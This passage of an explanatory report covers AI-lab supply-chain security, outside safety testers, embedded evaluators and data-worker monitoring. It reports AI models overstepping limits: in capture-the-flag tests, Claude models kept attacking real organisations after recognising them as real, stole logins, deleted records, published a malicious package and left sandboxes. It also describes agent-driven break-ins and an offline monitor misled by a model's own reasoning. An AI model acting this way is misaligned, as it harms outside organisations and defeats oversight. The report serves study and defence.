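Laboratories also depend on outside firms that have nothing to do with training data. These firms supply software for sales, hiring and office administration, which the laboratories connect to their internal systems. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, used this software to get into Anthropic.

Anthropic offers rewards to outsiders who test its systems and report weaknesses. Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying to break in themselves and failed, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral has reported the flaws to the software's makers, but neither it nor Anthropic has named them publicly.

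According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). Anthropic did not confirm this list (Big Bang News, *Hackeo a Anthropic*, 2026). It confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources, and IT systems, which it said held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners.

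Anthropic says the agents never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia, summarising *The Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic shut down the affected services until their makers confirmed the flaws were fixed, and that it found no sign of anyone else using them.

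The two companies also disagree about the test itself. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic wants customers to trust it, and Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the American government, so an alarming result helps promote its services.

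Alex Stamos, the security chief of Cognition, reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*. He thought Cathedral had found something significant and that Anthropic could have done much better with its outside software. His view deserves more weight than either company's, although Cognition is also an AI company.

Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes each laboratory as two companies, one that builds models under tight security and another that pays salaries and schedules meetings with ordinary business tools. The Cathedral test fits this description well, though the two sides overlap because staff discuss the models in the ordinary company's chat service and meetings. Infobae also reports that three researchers from Hacktron AI got into OpenAI in July through its public developer forum. They spent less than $3,000 on AI services and reached the internal code repository,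 which is part of core work.

Employees can also leak secrets. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in the executive meeting room. Vendors add risk, but a laboratory that moved all its data work in-house would still have to guard against leaks through its own staff and office software.

Anthropic's monitoring worked better against Cathedral than on the feedback platforms, where it missed misuse for weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Cathedral's people had spent days attacking Anthropic's software directly, which should have been easier to notice than contractors sending ordinary requests to a model. Still, more than 12 hours passed on the feedback platforms without an alarm, and the people there had access to a model that Anthropic considered dangerous.

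### What a security certificate covers

Most companies can't test every supplier's software by attacking it, so they usually ask for a security certificate. In the United States this is most often SOC 2, which is technically an auditor's report rather than a certificate. An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The audit always covers security, and the supplier can choose to add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

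The company describes the system that the auditor will examine and lists the controls it uses. A data vendor might state that it runs a background check on every contractor and closes each contractor's accounts within a day of the contract ending. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether these controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

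A Type 2 report is useful evidence that a vendor does what it claims, but auditors generally test samples. If 1 per cent of a vendor's contractors never had a background check, a random sample of 40 would include none of them about two times in three. A vendor can also leave its suppliers' controls and some of its own systems out of the description, so a client has to read the full report to learn what the auditor examined.

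Even a flawless SOC 2 report would not settle the questions these incidents raise. An auditor can confirm that a vendor checked its contractors' identities and criminal records without assessing whether those checks would stop someone who wanted help with a weapon. The auditor can also confirm that Mercor had rules for approving outside code, but cannot guarantee that a trusted library will never contain malicious code, even for 40 minutes. The report provides evidence about access control and some kinds of monitoring, but almost none about safety review and none about what the training data would teach a model.

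### Changes since April 2026

The clearest changes are in Anthropic's own systems. The company closed the contractors' route to its models, and in April it ended the gap in its biological filters. In July, after its models had breached real companies' systems during tests on a partner's badly configured equipment, it also promised to check the infrastructure of outside testing partners more rigorously (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

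Anthropic's promise covers firms that test models, not firms that supply training data. OpenAI's new requirements in August did not cover data vendors either. Meta's pause put commercial pressure on Mercor but did not set a security standard for other vendors to follow. Mercor was still paying 30,000 contractors in August, so the breach had not driven away most of its business. Laboratories may have tightened their private contracts, but outsiders rarely see these.

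Laboratories could reduce the risk considerably by matching each worker's access to the task. A doctor who compares two finished answers does not need access to a live model. One who has to talk to the model can usually do so with the biological filters on. Only certain red teamers need the filters off. A laboratory could vet that much smaller group itself, record what they do and end their access when the project finishes. This would cost far less than vetting 50,000 people to the same standard.

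## Safety testing by outside partners

Like red teamers on feedback platforms, evaluation partners use unreleased models with the filters off. These partners are outside organisations that build or run safety tests for laboratories. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that one partner, the security firm Irregular, had built. The break-ins went back to January, and neither company had noticed them.

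### Why developers use outside testers

A laboratory can test whether a model can hack into a company by simulating one for it to attack, but its staff can build only a limited number of simulations and tend to test for problems they already expect. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners provide an independent assessment and more varied test settings than it could build alone.

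Outside testers also bring rare skills. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams examined whether GPT-5 could deceive people, carry out long tasks alone, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. They used their own methods, and their results supplemented OpenAI's own tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the outside testers of an earlier model, o3: the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received both early and near-final versions of the model.

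Released models have filters that block most requests for help with hacking. Anthropic left these filters and its misuse monitoring off in the tests that Irregular built. It wanted to measure what the underlying models could do, as did OpenAI in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The models still had their safety training, which Anthropic leaves out for some other tests.

With the filters off, the test environment is the main protection for everyone outside it. Hacking tests put unusual strain on that environment. Anthropic points out that these tests push a model to keep trying and to look for ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 will probably do so at some point.

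### Who controls each part of a test

The break-ins all happened during capture-the-flag exercises. In these, the model gets a made-up scenario and has to retrieve a secret, called the flag, from another machine on a simulated network. The developer supplies the model, usually through an online connection that keeps the weights on the developer's computers. The partner designs the machines the model attacks. A program called a harness carries the model's commands to those machines and returns the results.

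The table sets out who was responsible for each part of the tests that went wrong.

| Part of the test | Who was responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model and filters | Anthropic | Anthropic left the filters off on purpose |
| Written instructions | Anthropic | They told the model it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag |
| Simulated companies | Irregular | One invented company had the same name as a real website |
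| Network | Irregular built the environment; the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access | The connection to the internet was open |
| Harness | Anthropic, in at least one test | The command for giving up did not work |
| Transcripts and network logs | Both | Neither company reviewed them thoroughly enough |

Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened on a sealed network. In July it also thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were off limits. If both judgements are correct, either company could have prevented the incidents by doing its own part properly.

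### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

Anthropic began a review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had broken into a real organisation. It notified Irregular on July 27 and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

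Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. It could not reach the invented company it was supposed to attack, so it attacked the real one with the same name. It took login details, downloaded user data and deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real and continued the attack.

In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it identified the target as real. This was probably luck, because when Anthropic reran the test from various points in the record, the model usually continued the attack.

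Anthropic had believed the test environment was sealed, and it says Irregular did not know about the open connection either. It attributes the mistake to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but does not explain what the companies misunderstood or which one was supposed to check the connection. Each may have assumed the other had done it. Irregular has given little detail, but a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* said that the firm's own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's collaboration and transparency.

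Anthropic had generally been reviewing only a sample of its test records, which is a poor way to find something this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a company picks 10 per cent of its records at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47, or about 47 per cent.

With a 1 per cent sample, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Live monitoring would have had a much better chance. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have left plenty of time to stop it.

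Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to look for runs with internet access, also missed an incident because the agents overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's machine in January. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the test going. The model then found a way onto the internet, broke into the machine and read one person's private information. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* says Irregular built the tests in all four incidents, but in this one Anthropic's own software was also at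 fault.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for web addresses and other signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, which Claude then examined more closely. The search found the same four incidents, spanning seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

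This result is fairly reassuring because the search found all the known cases again. But another model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the three incidents from July, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its environment was simulated. The company's new live monitors caught the attacks reliably.

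Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have restrained Opus 4.7 but not Mythos 5.

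Newer models behave better, but they still need a sealed environment. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes another test, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than most earlier models to suspect that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

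### The UK institute's open test

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported problems in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The filters were off, as in Irregular's tests, but in this case the institute had connected the test to the internet on purpose. That was its standard practice at the time, and it has since changed it.

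The institute's rate of nine runs in 43, or 21 per cent, is not comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because the institute's runs were all attempts at one challenge with an open connection, while Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of tests. But the institute's result suggests that agreeing on internet access beforehand does little to make it safe.

Testers have reason to want a connection to outside networks, because real attackers have one and a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do. Some security specialists would give up that realism. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, who wants a true air gap, meaning no such connection at all. This would be difficult for an outside partner because it would also cut the partner off from the developer's computers. The partner would then have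 to get its own copy of the model's weights, which developers are very reluctant to hand out, or run the whole test on the developer's premises.

### What Anthropic now asks of its testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. When it resumed them, it set practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it follows the same practices itself.

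Tests should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the tester should check this setup before every test. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner will first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits.

Before the real test, the partner should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, while people watch closely. The partner should also make sure the challenge can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. In the January incident, the target became unreachable during the run, so a check beforehand would not have been enough.

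The instructions should list the permitted targets and actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants testers to phrase these limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact. If a statement of fact turns out to be false, as it did in Irregular's tests, the model may doubt everything else it sees. A monitor that knows the limits should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. It should alert a person and end the test if the model crosses a limit.

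It is not entirely clear how binding these practices are. On August 31 Anthropic wrote that it had "asked" its partners to commit to them, and called them best practices. By September 9 it was calling them requirements that partners "must meet" before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic can enforce them fairly easily, since a partner cannot run a test without access to the model. But neither post mentions outside inspections or penalties for breaking the terms, and the public cannot read the contracts.

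Most of these practices deal with a model escaping a test, but testers, like data vendors, are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It also did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that an AI agent had attacked an outside organisation.

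OpenAI instead has staff from the four outside organisations it chose in November work on its own premises. This makes it clearer who is responsible for the network, but it also gives OpenAI more control over the people assessing it.

### A tester's independence

A developer can reasonably insist that a test be sealed, and this need not affect what the tester looks for or concludes. The harder problem is that the developer also chooses the testers, decides when they get access to a model and often has a say in what they publish.

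Muncaster cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release. Liam Byrne, a British MP, responded that Britain could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test the most advanced models in advance. The institute, METR and Frontier Design did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Although it is a government body, the institute evidently depended on Anthropic for access.

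METR's investigation of the four incidents shows how much access a developer can choose to give outside investigators. METR had published a proposal on July 28 for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on September 9, allows METR to examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic said METR could have as much time as it needed. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. It published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from the investigation.

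### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then. A test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began during development. Much of the risk also depends on whether a company monitors its models properly, and a tester cannot learn that from the model alone.

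On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

On September 18, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators may see, how they should report or who should pay them. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published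 an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on October 15, is stronger. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what the company removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so Anthropic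 seems to have made concessions in the negotiations.

Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company concedes the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is surely that a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners.

METR's November 5 report concluded that Anthropic's AI models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk had been redacted. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Because of the redactions,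 outsiders can weigh her reading only against the published part of the report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

The table compares the arrangements for OpenAI's assessors with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model design; narrow redactions |
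| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests models and their safeguards | Narrower access and publication rights than METR; other business with Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months examining whether models covertly work against their developers | Restricted contact with employees; OpenAI can request redactions |
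| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, and tests its monitoring | First phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Covers only those tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but several researchers say the company has not provided it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI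 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the terms well short of Altman's promise. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and describe how it weakens the conclusions.

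Assessors benefit from talking to employees, who can tell them where to look. OpenAI's employees may now hesitate to talk. The company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reposted CNBC report, says that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

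## How contract workers are monitored

Vendors and their clients collect a lot of information about contract workers, mostly to check that they are at work and completing tasks quickly. Some of it could also expose fraud or leaks. But workers who notice something wrong with a task may have nobody to tell. In 2026, workers in Nairobi who had seen intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses went to journalists.

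### What the systems record and who gets the data

Arends interviewed a Sama worker, identified as Grace, who worked in Nairobi from 10 pm to 6 am. Besides the biometric check-in and Meta's tracker, she used Zoho, Sama's attendance software. By her account, these systems let Sama monitor her attendance and Meta monitor her work. This is one person's description, and neither company answered Arends's questions.

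Managers can also supervise people directly in offices. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 37 of the 67 people who described where they worked had always worked on site, and only three had always worked remotely. One manager had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. A content moderator described nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes.

Mercor's time tracker runs on contractors' own computers. Data-breach lawsuits allege that Mercor passed information from those computers to its clients. Mercor calls the suits speculative. If the allegation is true, a laboratory may have received data from the homes of people it does not employ. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring and unpaid waiting time, though the settlement does not establish whether the claims were true.

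American raters judge search results and AI answers for Google, but companies such as Telus and GlobalLogic employ them. At least seven subcontracted staffing firms employ some of GlobalLogic's raters. The most detailed account of raters' conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 American data workers at 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. A Telus worker described a timer in RatersHub, the program raters use, that measures each task. Another said Telus scored its raters every week on quality-control tasks. A rater at the staffing firm Digitive never got a clear answer about what the company was collecting or why.

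On gig platforms, data about workers also affects who gets work. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) draws on 639 completed questionnaires from workers on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, and focus groups with 26 people. Participants felt that platforms reduced them to their ratings, statistics and task history. Preliminary findings suggest that task-allocation software disadvantages less experienced workers. Some Egyptians reach Microsoft's task platform through Clickworker, which handles their registration and payment while Microsoft receives their judgements. The study did not examine tracking software.

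| Tool | What it records | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric check-in and Zoho at Sama | Identity and attendance | Sama |
| Meta's tracker at Sama | Breaks and output | Meta, by Grace's account |
| Mercor's time tracker | Hours worked and, according to the lawsuits, screenshots | Mercor; the lawsuits allege that clients received some computer data |
| RatersHub timer | Time spent on each task | Unclear to raters, though one says it determines pay |
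| Quality-control tasks at Telus | A weekly score for each rater | Telus |
| Ratings and task history on gig platforms | Past performance and experience | The platform, which uses such data to allocate tasks |

### How time limits affect quality

AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 69 per cent of the workers they surveyed had an average estimated time for each task, which in practice often works as a limit. More than half of this group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One Telus rater gave the example of having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, when the video might last three hours. A rater who took ten minutes would still be paid for only five. At the $14 an hour that another Telus rater earned, this would reduce the real wage to $7 an hour.

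Bianet describes similar pressure on a contractor it calls Victoria, who had been working 20 hours a week for a leading laboratory through an unnamed expert platform. The client then sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and the platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project also tripled, and Victoria got three hours of work in her last two weeks. She left after little more than two months, so the project lost whatever she had learned about the job.

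Some shortcuts came from the employer. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said the company told raters working on Google's AI models to "just ask Gemini" when they did not know something, instead of spending an hour on their own research. If Gemini gave a rater the same false information as the model under review, the rater would approve the error. Other vendors forbid contractors to use chatbots for this kind of judgement.

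In late 2024, Google also stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the knowledge to judge, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. This probably produces more ratings, but a rater without medical training may not recognise that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, even if they understand the rest of it.

Time limits can distort red teaming too. A former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors, had two hours to make a model break its rules, and anyone who failed in that time earned nothing. This encourages people to look for quick, familiar tricks, when a dangerous weakness might take a day to find. It could also mislead the laboratory about how often attacks fail. If 100 people try, 20 succeed, and the system discards the 80 expired tasks, the laboratory sees only the successes. It is unclear whether Outlier kept records of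 expired tasks.

The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity relies on workers' own accounts. The two groups recruited people through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted those with complaints, and their report includes no reply from Google or the vendors. They say that 87 per cent of workers regularly get tasks they lack training for, but their breakdown adds up to 83 per cent, and 37 points of that come from people who said it happened at least once a month.

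None of the three studies measured whether time pressure made the work less accurate. A vendor could find out fairly cheaply. Suppose it wants to know whether cutting the time for a rating from ten minutes to five raises the error rate from 5 to 8 per cent. It could divide raters into two groups at random and give both groups items with known answers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it would need about

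7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,055 ratings in each group.

The factor 7.84 comes from those two statistical standards. The ratings would take about 264 hours and cost roughly $4,000 at the survey's median wage of $15 an hour. The vendor would need more ratings if each person rated many items, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar. Even so, the test would cost far less than a training run on faulty ratings.

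### What monitoring can catch

Biometric checks make it harder for someone else to take a worker's shift, while time trackers, screenshots and test items can expose false hours, leaks and careless work. These measures could help with safety as well as productivity, but vendors do not appear to publish how many frauds or leaks they find this way, so it is hard to judge whether the benefits justify such close surveillance.

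Known failures show the limits of time trackers. Mercor's retail expert switched hers off. When vendors' contractors misused Anthropic's models, a tracker would probably have shown them as busy. To catch them, someone would have had to compare their requests to the models with their assigned tasks. The laboratory is better placed than a vendor to do this because the requests pass through its systems.

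Monitoring can also harm workers. Bianet cites research by the American Psychological Association in which electronically monitored employees were nearly twice as likely as unmonitored employees to say their job harmed their mental health. Employers may monitor stressful jobs more closely, so monitoring did not necessarily cause all of this difference.

An employer can drop some surveillance without weakening security. In 2024, contractors who worked on Google Help for the consultancy Accenture negotiated a union contract that bans keystroke and mouse monitoring. Such a ban need not stop either company from recording who opens a confidential file or checking the quality of finished work, which would be more useful for safety than counting keystrokes.

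### The footage from Meta's smart glasses

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. To improve the assistant, Meta sent footage to Sama in Nairobi, where workers labelled plants, vehicles and other everyday objects.

Sama workers told the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* that the footage also showed people undressing, having sex and using the toilet. The newspapers, which published these accounts on February 27, 2026, had spoken to more than 30 Sama employees, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers say Meta Ray-Ban AI glasses expose intimate moments* (2026) recounts one clip in which the wearer put the glasses on a bedside table, and his wife then came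 in and undressed. Other clips showed bank cards. One worker thought the people in the footage could not have known they were being recorded.

Meta states in its privacy policies that people may review users' content to improve its products. It is less clear how much the wearers had agreed to. Fortune (2026) attributes the footage to users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. But The Decoder reports that the assistant automatically processes speech, images and sometimes video, that Meta may share this data with third parties, and that users cannot turn the processing off. Even wearers who had knowingly agreed could not consent on behalf of other people in the room.

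The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* adds that the workers could see people's faces and personal documents but had no way to flag footage they believed someone had recorded without consent. They risked their jobs if they refused the work, and Sama's confidentiality agreements limited what they could say in public. Meta may already have known that it was sending such footage to Nairobi. Its software recorded the workers' bathroom breaks, but because they could not flag clips, Meta could not learn from them how often they received such footage.

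According to Grace, Meta emptied the workers' queues of tasks around midnight on the day the investigation appeared. A search for the sources followed, with the warning "if we find you, we are going to deal with you." Sama announced 1,108 redundancies on April 16, after Meta ended its contract with the company. Naftali Wambalo, co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers who had spoken out. Meta had not responded to that allegation when The Next Web reported it, but had said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with Meta wanting to distance itself from a scandal, regardless of who had spoken out.

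After the story became public, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March to ask how it handled the footage. Kenya's data protection office confirmed on March 31 that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative, and HapaKenya reports that more than 150 organisations signed a letter of support. In the United States, a class action accuses Meta of falsely advertising the glasses as private. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs extended the suit on August 31 to bystanders who appeared in the recordings.

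### Whom workers can tell

Workers can report a harmful task only if they recognise it as harmful, and many do not know enough to do so. An American worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk had labelled satellite images and still wondered what the buyer used them for. The same images could help farmers or guide weapons. When a client uses a codename, workers also cannot look up what the company does.

Raters can spot some problems without knowing who the client is. A rater in Arkansas, working on a GlobalLogic project, got an answer recommending ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. The rater knew the claim was false. A low rating can steer training away from that one answer, but the developer can't learn from it why the answer was dangerous or whether the model often gives such advice. Several raters complained to AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they could not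 give feedback detailed enough to improve the model.

Workers can sometimes skip a task or pass it to someone senior. But more than 60 per cent of respondents who answered on this point did so at least occasionally just because they had too little time, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. Unless workers have to enter a reason in the software, a manager cannot tell whether they skipped a task because it was dangerous or because it was long.

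On Victoria's project, people raised problems in Slack, where team leaders rarely answered requests for clarification. Some leaders had put "No DMs!" on their profiles to discourage private messages. Bianet says that platforms monitored Slack channels for disgruntled contractors, but does not explain how. Contractors on the project worried that a single bad rating could end their work, so they had little reason to post complaints that their managers could read.

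Fear of punishment is common in the other studies too. Of the 63 people who answered a question from Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up and 42 named strict confidentiality agreements. Nearly all the survey's respondents had been content moderators, and most were out of work, so these proportions may not hold for people who label data today. A participant in one of the Egyptian focus groups recalled that workers had complained together about a pay cut and been banned. Raymond and colleagues recommend that platforms set up mediation for disputes with clients.

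Laboratory employees have more ways to raise concerns than data workers do. Anthropic's staff can report concerns anonymously and may talk to METR about the test incidents. Employees can still fear for their jobs, as some at OpenAI reportedly have since the October dismissals. But they usually know which model a task is for and can speak to the people training it. Data workers often lack both advantages, whatever legal protection their country may give whistleblowers.

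Unions can raise concerns without naming the worker who noticed them. The union behind the American survey helped Google's search raters win their first pay rise in 2023, though raters at GlobalLogic have alleged retaliation for speaking out. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, recommends giving data workers ways to raise concerns collectively and requiring companies to disclose their supply chains. Its recommendations are based on existing research and consultations in Asia and Africa.

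A laboratory could also add a button to the labelling software so that workers can send safety concerns directly to its own staff. Each report would include the task's number, so it would reach the right team even if the worker knew the client only by a codename. The laboratory would have to keep the worker's name from the vendor. It would also have to pay for the time spent writing the report, because a worker with five minutes for a task would otherwise lose money by using the button.

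## How contracts and liability affect oversight

A button for reporting dangerous tasks would cost far less than a training run, but whether a laboratory or vendor adds such a check depends partly on who pays for it, who is liable if something goes wrong and how long the companies expect to work together.

Four features of outsourcing can reduce oversight even when everyone involved wants safe models. Buyers tend to check what they can measure. A buyer that closely supervises another firm's workers may legally become their employer. Companies usually know little about firms they have no contract with. A vendor that could lose its client next quarter has less reason to invest in better checks.

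### Paying for what a client can measure

A client that orders 10,000 ratings can count and time them, but it cannot easily see how carefully a rater considered each answer. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a standard work in the economics of contracts.

In a simple version of their model, a rater divides effort between speed (t₁) and care (t₂). The client pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of speed and α₂ for each unit of care. Effort is tiring, and its cost to the rater, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total. The rater keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so they will put effort into both speed and care only if

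α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂),

where C′ is the cost of one more unit of effort. If speed earns even slightly more than care, the rater can raise their pay by shifting effort to speed, without working any harder. A client that cannot measure care cannot pay a bonus for it, so α₂ is zero. Any bonus for speed then draws all the effort away from care.

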